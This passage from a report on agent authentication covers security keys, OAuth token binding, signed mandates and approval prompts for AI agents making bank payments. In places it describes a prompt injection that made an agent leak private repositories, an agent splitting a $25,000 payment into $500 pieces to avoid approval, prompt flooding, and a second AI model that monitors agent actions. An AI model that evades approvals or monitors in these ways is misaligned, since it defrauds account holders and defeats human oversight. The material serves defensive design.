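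Even if the signers had seen every field of the transaction, they would have had to recognise that one number meant "run this other program with full control of our wallet" rather than "make an ordinary transfer". A trustworthy screen can therefore show every field without making clear what the transaction will do. The signers could have calculated the transaction's hash on an unaffected computer and compared it with the one on the device, but people are unlikely to do this carefully every day.

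A bank is in a much better position because it can write the text itself from the record it is about to execute. For the $25,000 transfer, a small screen needs only this:

```
PAY 25,000.00 USD
once, from 20417733
to 88120456
Northgate Supplies
invoice 5521
```

If the text is too long for the screen, the device should make the user scroll to the end before it accepts an approval. Otherwise an attacker could put the payee's account number below the visible part. The bookkeeper should also compare the account number with one she already has, since the agent may have copied it from a forged invoice.

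Other agents' actions are harder to show on a small screen. The UT Austin quiz record contains a hash that identifies the exact questions, but the teacher can't read the questions from it. A thousand-line change to a program has the same problem. A service could display a summary, such as "delete customer database, 4 million rows", but the person would have to trust whatever produced it. The summary should come from the service that will perform the action, never from the agent that requested it.

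### A request sent to a second device

A bank can send the request to a phone that the agent can't use, instead of buying special tokens. Lindemann and Leddy report that many European banks already do this through their apps. They consider it inconvenient, because the customer has to find the phone, unlock it, open the notification, read the transaction again and approve it. For an occasional large payment, a second screen seems worth the inconvenience.

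*Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication* (CIBA) is a standard way to send such requests. An application asks a login server to contact a user on another device, and receives an access token if the user approves. In 2026, IBM, Auth0 and Yubico presented a design for AI agents that combines CIBA with a security key. In the version that Kaul describes on Yubico's website, the steps are:

1. An agent on IBM's watsonx platform proposes an action, and a consent engine decides whether company policy requires approval.
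2. If it does, Auth0 sends a request to the person responsible through a separate channel. The request includes details such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X."
3. The person reviews the request, then approves or rejects it.
4. For the riskiest actions, the person must also tap a YubiKey.
5. Once Auth0 has the approval, CIBA lets it issue a token with which the application can proceed.

Sending the details by a separate route improves on asking for a touch on the agent's own computer. Kaul also claims that it gives "clear proof that a specific, verified human authorized the action", but whether it does depends on choices the description doesn't specify.

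In CIBA, the application that wants approval normally supplies the description the person sees. An agent that has taken control of that application could ask for approval to pay $25 and then use the resulting token to request $25,000. The bank can prevent this by writing the description from its own record of the pending payment. Alternatively, Auth0 could put the approved details in the token, and the bank could refuse any payment that doesn't match them.

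Kaul also doesn't specify which device displays the details or which one the YubiKey connects to. If the bookkeeper reads the request on her phone but taps a key plugged into her laptop, the laptop controls which challenge the key signs. She should use the key with her phone instead, for example over NFC.

Auth0 also has to use a hash of the action as the challenge. Otherwise the only link between the key's signature and the $500,000 is an entry in Auth0's log, which somebody could alter. An access token isn't a substitute, because it comes from the login server and isn't signed by the person's key.

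A bank could build a good version of this with existing security keys. It would write the text from its record and send it to the bookkeeper's phone. The bank's page on the phone would request an assertion with the record's hash as the challenge, and the bookkeeper would read the text and hold her key against the phone. An agent confined to the laptop could not change the text or the challenge. But the phone would still be an ordinary host, and if it were compromised, the bank would have the same problem again. Breckenridge and colleagues note that phone agents commonly work through accessibility tools, which can read the screen and simulate taps. A phone that runs its own agent is therefore a poor choice for approvals.

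Their Countersign app for Android relies less on the phone's ordinary software. The phone's secure hardware holds the signing key and requires a fingerprint or other biometric for each signature. The app blocks other programs from drawing over its approval screen. With each approval, the service requests a new statement from Google that the app is genuine and the phone's system software is unmodified. The researchers tested the app on a Pixel 7.

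The secure hardware can register that the fingerprint matched but can't detect what was on the screen at the time. The bank must therefore trust Android, and Google's check of it, to connect the fingerprint to what the screen showed. Google's check might miss an attack since the last restart, because the phone measures its system software only when it starts. On an iPhone, the service gets less evidence that the operating system is intact, and the app must enforce the biometric check.

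According to Breckenridge and colleagues, common approval apps such as Duo Mobile, Microsoft Authenticator and Okta Verify tie an approval to an identifier that the service chose, rather than to the message the user saw. They typically accept a tap on the touchscreen, which software can simulate, and often allow fallback to a text message. These compromises may be acceptable for a login, but they leave the evidence for a payment incomplete.

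### Comparing the options

For a business like the bookkeeper's, a phone and security key are the best choice now, because they need no new hardware and an attacker would have to compromise a second device. A token with its own screen is better for very large payments, if the bank supports one and checks the text the token signed. With every option below, the person must still read and understand the action.

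| Option | What displays the action | What has to be trustworthy | What the signature covers | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenless security key on the agent's computer | The bank's page | The whole computer | The record's hash, through the challenge | Available |
| Secure Payment Confirmation | The browser | The browser and operating system | Displayed payment details and the challenge | Draft standard; payments only; support for security keys unsettled |
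| Android Protected Confirmation | The phone's TEE | The phone's hardware and TEE software | The displayed text | Discontinued |
| Token with a screen, with or without a keypad | The token | The token and its maker | The displayed text, if the token includes it and the bank checks it | Products exist, but WebAuthn has no standard way to send them the text |
| Hardware wallet with a purpose-built app | The wallet | The wallet, its maker and the app | The displayed message | Prototype |
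| Phone app with an attested key | The app | The phone's operating system and Google's or Apple's checks | The message that the app displayed | Prototype |
| CIBA request with a security key | Usually a phone | The phone, the login server and whatever wrote the description | The action only if its hash is the challenge; otherwise just a login | Can be built with existing products |

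## Delegating to an agent, and what the login still proves

Even with a good display, it isn't practical for the bookkeeper to approve everything her agent does. If the agent sends the bank 400 requests in an eight-hour day, she would have to approve one every 72 seconds on average. Most of the requests only look up a balance or an invoice, and nobody would keep using an agent that needed a touch for each one. She has to delegate, and the easiest way is to log in and let the agent use her session.

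### One touch, 400 requests

At 9:00 she touches her security key, and the bank checks the assertion. The bank's server then generates a random string, the session token, and sends it to her browser as a cookie. The browser attaches the cookie to every later request, and the server looks it up to find the account. The server doesn't need the assertion again, so she could unplug the key at 9:01 and the agent could still work until 17:00.

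None of the 400 requests existed when the key signed the login challenge, so the signature can't cover any of them.

Part of the day's log might look like this, with a last column that the bank doesn't have:

```
time   account          session  request                     really made by
09:00  bookkeeper-0173  7f31     log in, assertion valid     the bookkeeper
09:06  bookkeeper-0173  7f31     view invoices               the bookkeeper
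11:32  bookkeeper-0173  7f31     pay 180.00 to 55310972      the agent
14:00  bookkeeper-0173  7f31     pay 25,000.00 to 88120456   the agent
15:47  bookkeeper-0173  7f31     download a year's payments  a thief
```

An ordinary session token is a *bearer token*, which means the server accepts it from anyone who presents it, including a thief who has copied the session cookie from a user's laptop. The thief's internet address may look unfamiliar, but malware can route the requests through the user's own computer. An agent that runs in the cloud will also have an unfamiliar address, for a legitimate reason.

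Merchants have the same problem. According to the FIDO Alliance, once software can browse and buy, they lose their simplest safeguard, knowing that "the customer was here."

Shorter sessions limit the damage. If the bank ended each session after an hour, a stolen cookie would work for an hour at most. The bookkeeper would touch her key eight times a day, but each touch would still sign only a login, not the 50 or so requests that followed it.

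### OpenAI's key at the door

OpenAI has tried requiring a physical key for access. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, now called Daybreak Access, gives vetted security researchers models that refuse fewer cybersecurity requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (30 April 2026) announced that individual members would have to turn on a stricter login setting from 1 June. The setting disabled passwords and recovery by email or text message but still allowed software passkeys.

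OpenAI later decided to require hardware. According to the FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI Will Gate Its Most Capable Cyber Models*, individual members would need a hardware-backed passkey from 1 September or fall back to the default models. Yubico (2026), which sells keys for the programme, says the rule disrupts a criminal trade in compromised accounts. That seems a fair claim, because a seller can't send a buyer a copy of a hardware key. (The seller could still post the key itself.)

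The rule was looser than the announcements suggested. In August, OpenAI's help page gave a deadline of 1 September, and Yubico wrote on that day that the rule now applied to "all" members. A later version of the help page gives existing individual users until 1 October. Organisations follow a separate process.

For individuals, OpenAI has quite strict requirements for the security key. The key model must have current FIDO2 certification, the private key must be impossible to export, and the device must supply attestation at enrolment. OpenAI currently refuses two TrustKey models, the T110 and T120. However, each account needs only one such key, and its holder may also sign in with other passkeys. Having a hardware key on the account therefore doesn't show that anyone used it for a particular login. OpenAI could tell from the credential identifier whether someone did, but its published rule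 doesn't require people to log in with the hardware key.

Organisations get GPT-6 Cyber, the strongest cyber model, by another route. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced it on 5 November for approved organisations only. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* tells them to enforce single sign-on, so staff log in through their employer's own system. By default, API access to the model also works only from listed internet addresses. The instructions don't mention a physical key. In April, OpenAI had let organisations attest that their single sign-on resisted phishing, and synced passkeys resist phishing too.

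Programs in those organisations call the models with a project's API key, which is another bearer token. The address list makes a stolen API key harder to use from outside. Inside the organisation, a log entry with that key shows which project made the request, but not which employee or agent.

OpenAI's help pages don't describe having to touch the security key again for each request on either route. For someone who logs in personally, OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* shortens sessions and lets them see and end each active one. If someone uses a recovery key, the account stays locked for 48 hours, which gives the real owner time to object. These are sensible defences against account theft, but they don't show which person asked a model to take a given action.

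OpenAI also found an error in the programme's identity verification process and removed access from the affected individual accounts. A hardware key on one of those accounts could have worked correctly and still led an investigator to someone OpenAI hadn't properly verified.

### Tying the session to a machine

The first improvement makes a stolen token useless on another computer. *Demonstrating Proof of Possession* (DPoP) does this for OAuth, the standard that lets a program use a person's account without their password. OAuth gives the program an *access token*, which serves the same purpose as the cookie. With DPoP, the program also has a key pair, and the login server puts a hash of the public key in the token.

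For each request, the program signs a small proof. For a payment at two o'clock, its contents might be:

```
{"jti":"(random identifier)",
 "htm":"POST",
 "htu":"https://api.bank.example/payments",
 "iat":1796306400,
 "ath":"(hash of the access token)"}
```

The bank checks the signature, confirms that the public key matches the hash in the token, and compares the method and address with the request. It also rejects old or repeated proofs. A thief who copies only the token can't make a valid proof.

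A DPoP proof doesn't cover the body of the request, which usually contains the amount and payee. If the agent made a $180 payment and a $25,000 payment in the same second, the two proofs would differ only in their random identifiers. The signature therefore links a request to a key, but it doesn't count as approval of the payment.

*Device Bound Session Credentials*, a proposal from Google's Chrome team, does something similar for browser cookies:

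1. When the bookkeeper logs in, the bank asks her browser to create a new key pair, ideally in the computer's security chip.
2. The bank files the public key and issues a cookie that lasts, say, ten minutes.
3. Before the cookie expires, the browser signs a fresh challenge from the bank and receives a new cookie.

A thief with a copied cookie would then have ten minutes at most. During an eight-hour day, the browser would renew the cookie about 48 times without requiring a touch of the security key, since nobody would tolerate 48 prompts. The renewals therefore don't show whether the bookkeeper was at her desk.

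Both methods rely on the private key staying on one machine, but they don't control which programs on that machine can use it. An agent working in the bookkeeper's browser sends its requests through the bound session just as she does. Malware can do the same by controlling the browser, without copying the key.

Where the program keeps its DPoP key also matters, and Ganesan points out that OAuth 2.1 does not specify this. If an agent's key is in an ordinary file, a thief can copy it along with the token. Even when the key is in hardware, malware that can use the key may prepare proofs with future dates and send them to another computer. The bank can prevent this by requiring each proof to contain a recent value that the bank supplied.

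The Shai-Hulud worm of 2025 and 2026 stole tokens for GitHub and for npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, and used them to publish copies of itself in the victims' packages. Ganesan blames long-lived tokens that worked from any machine. Bound tokens would have been useless on the attackers' computers, but the worm was already running on the victims' machines and might have published from there.

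### A name and limits for the agent

The agent should have its own identity, such as "invoice-agent-01", and its own key, instead of using the bookkeeper's session. The bank can then list the agent's requests separately and disable the agent without locking out the bookkeeper. Ganesan notes that some companies already sell directories in which each agent has a human sponsor.

This works only if the agent can't also use the bookkeeper's session. If a company registers its agent but runs it in her logged-in browser, the agent's payments will appear under her name. The agent needs at least a separate browser profile, and preferably a separate machine.

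The agent's name doesn't show whose authority the agent is using. *Token exchange*, an OAuth standard from 2020, adds that information. The agent gives a login server one token for the bookkeeper and another for itself, and receives a new token that names the bookkeeper as the *subject* and the agent as the *actor*. The standard also allows impersonation, in which the new token names only the subject. Systems that need attribution should disable this option, because the token wouldn't show that an agent had acted.

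Commercial support exists. FusionAuth, a maker of login software, has added token exchange in its version 1.70 for agents that act for users.

An agent may pass work to a second agent, and the token can record the earlier actor inside the current actor's entry. Under the standard, services are to treat these earlier names as information only and base access decisions on the subject and the current actor. The chain of names can help an investigator, but each earlier entry is reliable only if the login servers recorded it correctly.

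The token still needs to limit what the agent can do. Ganesan describes a 2025 incident in which a malicious issue posted on a public GitHub repository made an agent read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. The agent's token gave access to every repository the user could open. A token that named both the user and the agent would have made the log clearer but wouldn't have stopped the leak.

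*Rich Authorization Requests* lets a program ask for detailed permissions instead of a broad one such as "payments". With all these additions, the bookkeeper's agent might receive this token:

```
{"iss":"https://login.example",
 "aud":"https://api.bank.example",
 "exp":1796310000,
 "sub":"bookkeeper-0173",
 "act":{"sub":"invoice-agent-01"},
 "cnf":{"jkt":"(hash of the agent's public key)"},
 "authorization_details":[
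   {"type":"supplier_payment",
    "paying_account":"20417733",
    "payees":["55310972","60284417"],
    "max_amount":"500.00","currency":"USD"}]}
```

Here *sub* is the subject, *act* is the actor and *cnf* contains the hash that DPoP needs. The bank would refuse the $25,000 transfer because both its payee and its amount are outside the limits.

Most agent tools are far from working this way. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to outside tools. Of those servers, 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth.

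Even this token contains nothing that the bookkeeper signed. The login server signed it, so the limits in it are the server's record of what she allowed. She may have clicked "Allow" on a page that listed them, or an administrator may have set them for the whole department. If she denies agreeing to them, the bank has to rely on the login server's records.

### A signed mandate

A *mandate* closes this gap because the bookkeeper signs the limits herself. Her existing security key can sign the mandate's hash as a challenge, just as it does for a single payment. A mandate for the invoice agent might be:

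```
{"type":"mandate","principal":"bookkeeper-0173",
 "agent_key":"(hash of the agent's public key)",
 "service":"bank.example","action":"single transfer",
 "from_account":"20417733",
 "payees":["55310972","60284417"],
 "daily_limit":"500.00","currency":"USD",
 "time_zone":"America/New_York",
 "fresh_signature_for":["other payee","over daily limit"],
 "starts":"2026-12-03","expires":"2026-12-31",
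 "nonce":"(16 random bytes, as text)"}
```

She should read the prompt on a display that the agent can't alter. A misleading display does more harm here than with a single payment, because one touch of the key could authorise a month of transfers. The prompt should state the payees, the limit and the expiry date, since she couldn't tell from "Allow invoice agent?" what she was approving.

On the first day, the bank might handle five requests like this:

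| Time | Request | Total paid under the mandate, if allowed | Bank's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:40 | $180 to 55310972 | $180 | Pays |
| 11:15 | $240 to 60284417 | $420 | Pays |
| 13:05 | $95 to 55310972 | $515 | Asks for a fresh signature; she doesn't give one |
| 14:00 | $25,000 to 88120456 | $25,420 | Asks for a fresh signature; she doesn't give one |
| 16:20 | $80 to 60284417 | $500 | Pays |

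The bookkeeper approved none of the agent's three payments individually. Her signature shows that she approved limits that covered all three. If the $80 payment was for an invoice that somebody had already paid, it was still within the mandate, but the bank can't use her signature to argue that she wanted to pay twice.

The mandate limits the loss from misuse but doesn't prevent it. An agent misled by an attacker could pay $500 to a listed account on each of the 29 days, a total of $14,500. That is a significant loss, though much less than an attacker could take through an open session. The agent could also pay $500 just before midnight and $500 just after, which the daily limit allows. Payments that repeatedly fall just below the limit or cluster around midnight are worth investigating.

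The bank has to keep the running total because the agent can't be trusted to do it and the signed text never changes. The bank must also reserve the money in the same step as it checks the limit. Otherwise, if two $300 requests arrived together, it might check both before recording either and let both through. If the agent used two banks, neither could enforce a shared limit without information from the other.

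The bookkeeper must be able to cancel the mandate early, ideally by phone and without her security key, so that losing the key doesn't force her to leave a misbehaving agent running. A false cancellation would cause her some inconvenience, but that is less serious. The bank should record when the cancellation took effect, since that time determines which payments the mandate covered.

How large a mandate should be, and which actions should always need a touch of the security key, depends on the risk of each action. The bank has to enforce the mandate on every channel that can move money, as it does with single approvals.

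### Shopping when the buyer is absent

Google's *Agent Payments Protocol* (AP2) uses signed mandates for purchases. In the first version, from September 2025, Google distinguished purchases made with the human present from those made with the human absent.

If the buyer is present, the shop and the buyer both sign a *cart mandate* that lists the exact goods and price. For attribution, the buyer's signature is close to the bookkeeper's signature on one payment. If the buyer will be absent, she signs an *intent mandate* beforehand. It contains an expiry time and a description of the request in ordinary language, and it may also list acceptable shops and products. The agent can then buy when it finds something suitable. The card network and the buyer's bank learn from a third document, the *payment mandate*, that an agent was involved and whether a person was present.

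An intent mandate can be harder to check than a $500 limit. Suppose the bookkeeper asks for "a quiet printer for the front office, under $400" and the agent buys one for $390. Software can check the price, but people may disagree about whether the printer is quiet. The agent normally writes the description she signs, so it could also leave out something she asked for. If she notices the omission only when the printer arrives, her signature will count against her.

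Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says that after such a purchase people will still ask what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. According to Kaushik, AP2 standardises how the parties define and communicate consent and delegation, and Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* standardises how they represent that consent and check it as evidence.

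Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google to work alongside AP2. In the FIDO Alliance's announcement, Mastercard's chief digital officer says Verifiable Intent creates a shared record of intent that the whole payments industry can rely on. This would be useful in a dispute because the shop, the card network and the bank could all examine the same evidence. But even after verifying the buyer's signature, they might not know what her screen had shown.

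Google and Mastercard contributed the two designs to the FIDO Alliance's Payments Technical Working Group on 28 April 2026, as a starting point for new specifications. That group's chairs come from Mastercard and Visa. The separate group on agent authentication is working on how people delegate to agents in general. According to the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, this second group wants agents to sign in for their users without holding the users' credentials. It plans technical extensions, profiles, architectural frameworks and advice on good practice.

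Neither group appears to have published a draft specification by early December. In September, FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, still described these mechanisms as "work ahead" in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). Meanwhile, EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for chip cards, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments.

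A bank can use mandates in its own systems before any of these groups finishes a standard. The standards matter more when someone else has to check a mandate, such as a shop that has never dealt with the bookkeeper. Until a common standard exists, that shop will be able to do little with a bank's private format.

### Ganesan's Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's proposal of November 2026 combines most of these repairs. Its *Agent Authenticator* is a background program that keeps the agent's private keys in secure hardware, never gives them to the agent, and signs for the agent only within a mandate. The runtime, the software that launches the agent, reads each service's address from the live network connection, so an agent that has followed a link to a fake bank can't request a signature meant for the real one. Browsers protect passkeys in much the same way.

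The design uses four kinds of key:

| Key | Where it is | Use | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver key | The person's own passkey authenticator | Signs mandates and individual approvals | Long |
| Identity key | The Agent Authenticator's secure hardware | Identifies the Agent Authenticator | As long as the device or cloud environment |
| Credential key | The same hardware, with a separate key for each agent and service | Signs the agent's requests | Until the mandate ends, or for one task in the cloud |
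| Evidence key | The same hardware | Signs the record of actions | Replaced periodically |

Only the approver key requires a human gesture. Ganesan recommends a device-bound passkey for it, so the bookkeeper could use her existing security key.

For each request, the Agent Authenticator signs a structure called AgentData. This contains the service's address and challenge, the hash of the mandate, the requested action, a counter and a grade for how well the hardware protects the keys. It also contains two flags, which replace user presence and user verification:

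```
mb = 1            the agent is acting within its mandate
ha = 1            a person approved this specific action
```

A request to pay a listed supplier $80 would have only *mb* set. If an action needs fresh approval, the Agent Authenticator sends a summary to the bookkeeper's device, and her key signs the hash of the AgentData. The request then has *ha* set and is sent with her assertion.

The flags are more useful than an ordinary touch flag because the bank can check the evidence behind them. It has the mandate, so it can work out whether the $80 was allowed, and it can verify her signature on the AgentData. A bank that accepted *ha* without that signature would only be trusting the Agent Authenticator.

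If all the checks pass, the bank issues a short-lived access token bound to the agent's key. If the bookkeeper approved a single transfer, the token should permit only that transfer, as with CIBA.

An agent can hand part of its work to another agent if its mandate permits this. The second agent gets a child mandate, which can't include services or actions missing from the first agent's mandate, expire later than it, or accept weaker key protection. Permissions therefore shrink or stay the same at every step.

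That rule alone may not protect a shared budget. If the invoice agent has a limit of $500 a day and gives three sub-agents $500 each, every child mandate is within the parent's limits, but the sub-agents could spend $1,500 together. The bank would have to count all their payments against the original mandate, so each request must be traceable to it. Ganesan does not specify how to do this.

Ganesan states that nobody has yet built a full Agent Authenticator, so no one has measured its performance or usability. The security analysis is informal, and a formal one remains future work. Ganesan judges that the design would have blocked three of the five incidents in the paper and contained the other two, including the GitHub leak. These inferences from how the attacks worked are reasonable, but they come from the designer and no one has tested them.

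The threat model excludes attackers with administrator or kernel privileges on the developer's machine. The Agent Authenticator must identify which program is requesting a signature, and on most desktop systems it does this by checking which process started which. An attacker with those privileges can defeat that check and use the agent's key for anything the mandate allows, but can't copy the key.

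Ganesan also argues that malicious code without administrator rights can't forge human approval. Such code can't forge the signature, but it could show false Windows prompts like those Mahdad and colleagues tested, which didn't need administrator rights either. The design lets a person sign a mandate on either the agent's computer or a phone, and the phone is much safer.

### Three statements about a payment

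Suppose the bookkeeper disputes a payment the agent made. Depending on the arrangement, the bank can say that she logged in, that she approved limits that cover the payment, or that she approved the payment itself. All three claims assume that the right person enrolled and used the key. The second and third also need evidence that she saw what she was signing.

| Arrangement | Statement the bank can support | What remains open |
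|---|---|---|
| Security key at login, then an ordinary session token | She logged in | Whether she, the agent or a thief made the payment |
| The same login with a bound token or cookie | She logged in, and the payment request used a key tied to that session | Which program on the machine made the request |
| Agent identity, token exchange and detailed permissions | She logged in, and the login server allowed this agent to make such payments | Whether she agreed to the agent's limits |
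| Mandate signed with her security key | She approved limits that contain the payment | Whether she would have approved this payment |
| Agent Authenticator with only *mb* set | She approved limits that contain the payment, and this agent's key signed the request | Whether the agent had been misled, or other software used its key |
| Fresh signature over the payment record, or *ha* with her assertion attached | She approved this payment | Whether she understood it |

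## Deciding which actions need a fresh approval

The bookkeeper's mandate lets the agent make payments alone up to a limit of $500 a day, and she signs for any payment beyond that. The bank gets its best evidence when she signs for a single payment, but only if she reads the request first. She will stop reading requests if the bank sends too many, so the bank should save them for actions that could do serious harm.

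### Sorting actions by the harm they could do

Four questions are enough to grade most actions:

1. *Can anyone undo it?* A regular supplier will usually return a duplicate payment, but a fraudster won't. Nobody can recall data that has leaked.
2. *How much could it lose?* For a standing order, the bank should count all the future payments together.
3. *Whom does it affect outside the account?* A leaked payment history also exposes the suppliers' account numbers.
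4. *Does it change the controls?* These include limits, keys, recovery addresses and alerts.

The bank should grade each action by its worst answer. Adding a security key lets whoever holds the new key approve everything else, but averaging the answers would make it look fairly safe, because it costs nothing, affects nobody else and is easy to reverse.

| Action | Worst answer | Approval |
|---|---|---|
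| View an invoice | Little harm on any question | None |
| Pay $180 to a listed supplier | Small loss, probably recoverable | The mandate covers it |
| Download a year's payments | Nobody can undo a leak | Fresh touch |
| Pay $25,000 to a new payee | Large loss, hard to recover | Fresh touch and a delay |
| Raise the daily limit to $50,000 | Changes the controls | Fresh touch, a delay and a second approver |
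| Add a key or change the recovery address | Changes the controls | Fresh touch, a delay and a second approver |

A change to the controls is as serious as the largest loss it makes possible. If the agent could raise the daily limit to $50,000 without a touch, it could then send the $25,000 without one. If the account held $400,000, a new key or recovery address would put all of it at risk, so the bank should treat either change like a transfer of the full balance. The bank can make lowering a limit easier than raising it. Removing a key can lock the owner out, so removal should also need a touch.

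The AI company Anthropic uses a similar ranking in *auto mode*, a setting of its coding agent Claude Code in which a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user. The default rules in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* block actions that cause irreversible losses, such as mass deletion. They also block disabling logs, installing SSH keys and editing the agent's own permissions, none of which destroys anything by itself.

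Two actions of the same type can deserve different grades. For example, deleting a file matters much less if there is a backup. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that permission prompts show whether the user could recover from the action. The service should determine whether recovery is possible itself rather than ask the agent.

A bank can grade its few types of action by hand, but an agent with hundreds of outside tools needs an automatic classifier, which will make mistakes. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested an AI model that sorted tools by their descriptions. In a simulation of rules that banned whole categories of action, the classifier let through 14% of the tools it should have stopped. If a service can't tell what an action will do, it should apply the stricter grade.

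### Splitting a large action into small ones

Suppose the mandate had only said "ask for a touch if a payment is over $500". The agent could have sent the $25,000 as 50 payments of $500, within minutes and without a single touch. The bank can prevent this by adding up the payments that she hasn't signed for individually:

```
ask for a touch if
   amount > 500
or unsigned total for the last 24 hours + amount > 500
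or unsigned total for the last 30 days  + amount > 4,000
```

Each line closes a gap that the previous one leaves open (the limits are illustrative):

| Rules in force | Most the agent can send without a touch |
|---|---|
| Single-payment limit | Any amount, in pieces of $500 |
| With the 24-hour total | $500 a day, or $15,000 in 30 days |
| With the 30-day total as well | $4,000 in 30 days |

The total has to cover every payee, agent and channel. If the bank kept a separate total for each payee, an attacker could spread the money over 50 accounts. Payments that the bookkeeper signs for should not count towards the total, because otherwise one large approved payment would mean that every later small one needed a touch. Her signature shouldn't reset the total either, or the agent could get a new allowance each time it asked her to approve something genuine. Other services can count deleted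 files or downloaded records in the same way.

Some harmful sequences of actions have no quantity to add up. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice rows into report.csv, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the violation is visible only in the file's history.

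The monitor records which files came from which data. It caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 without its memory of those steps. When it could block actions, one agent's harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attack runs. These were scripted tests with complete records of what the agent did, which real systems often lack.

### An approval budget

The time that approvals take each day is easy to estimate:

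```
time per day = actions per day × share needing a touch × seconds per approval
```

The time an approval takes depends on how carefully the person reads the prompt. Yan's participants took about 142 seconds to answer 18 prompts, or roughly 8 seconds each. Participants in a study by Hossain and colleagues took a median of 16 seconds with a bare prompt, and 33 to 39 seconds when the prompt included the relevant history. Including a little extra time for the PIN and touch, reasonable estimates are 8 seconds for someone who skims the prompt and 40 seconds for someone who reads it.

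The table uses the 400 daily requests from the earlier example. The numbers needing a touch are illustrative.

| What needs a touch | Approvals a day | Share | Time if she skims | Time if she reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 400 | 100% | 53 minutes | 4 hours 27 minutes |
| Every payment or change | 60 | 15% | 8 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Payments over $100, and control changes | 30 | 7.5% | 4 minutes | 20 minutes |
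| Payments over $500, and control changes | 12 | 3% | 1.6 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Payments over $5,000, and control changes | 3 | 0.75% | 24 seconds | 2 minutes |

Raising the threshold from $500 to $5,000 would save six minutes a day, but nine payments a day, totaling up to $45,000, would go through unsigned. That is too much risk for the time saved. Lowering the threshold to $100 would add 12 minutes a day and cover another 18 payments, worth at most $9,000 together. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the agent makes mistakes.

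The bank can also start from the time the bookkeeper has. If she can spare ten minutes a day for careful reading, she can approve 15 requests, which is enough for the $500 threshold but not the $100 one. The formula leaves out the time she will also lose to being interrupted.

### Whether people read what they approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. A better test is an experiment Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

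The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than someone paying real money. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. But even if people were three times as careful with their own accounts, they would still approve most of the dangerous requests.

Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Cosmic, a software company, reports from Anthropic's data that about 20% of new users' sessions run with full automatic approval, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they are still supervising it, but watching an agent doesn't produce a signature that ties them to its actions.

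*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt gave them too little information.

Research on security warnings suggests that even a few prompts a day can be too many. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, had 102 students install phone apps over 15 weekdays. The researchers told them to reject any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as permission to charge their credit card, and checked that they knew the list. The students averaged fewer than five warnings a day. Among those whose warnings always looked the same, the rejection rate for risky apps fell from 87% to 55%.

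This decline, called *habituation*, begins early. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review, describes a study in which attention to a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior* reports that habituation is also common in routine mobile payments. So the bookkeeper may not read what she approves, even though the ten-minute budget gives her enough time.

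Attackers already exploit careless approval of login prompts. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes attackers who use a stolen password to send hundreds of prompts to the owner's phone, until the owner approves one by accident or to stop the prompts. *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022) reports that about 1% of users in Microsoft's studies accept a simple request on the first try. At that rate, if an attacker sent one request to each of 100 employees and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would accept is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

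None of these studies tested people approving an agent's actions with a hardware key. The closest evidence is the experiment by Mahdad and colleagues, in which students touched their keys for nearly all the deceptive logins. A security key stops an attacker on another computer from flooding its owner with prompts, because the key must be connected to the computer that makes the request. But an agent on the bookkeeper's own computer can still flood her with prompts, since each transfer it submits can make the key blink.

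Entering a PIN and touching a key takes more effort than clicking "approve", which might make people pause, but it might also become automatic. The bank should assume that people will become habituated to approving with a key as they do to clicking "approve", because habituation affects how they read the screen, which they do before touching the key.

### Remedies and what they cost

Clearer approval requests help people reject harmful actions. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions, half of them about harmful requests. They approved 55.0% of the harmful requests with a conventional prompt and 24.2% with one that stated the combined effect of the agent's steps. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Showing the exact details of the action lowered the rate to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a plain log of the agent's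 earlier actions lowered it to 32.5%. The further drop to 24.2% may have been due to chance. Approvals of legitimate requests fell slightly, from 91.7% to 85.8%. Harmful requests are much rarer in ordinary work, so people would probably be less alert than these volunteers.

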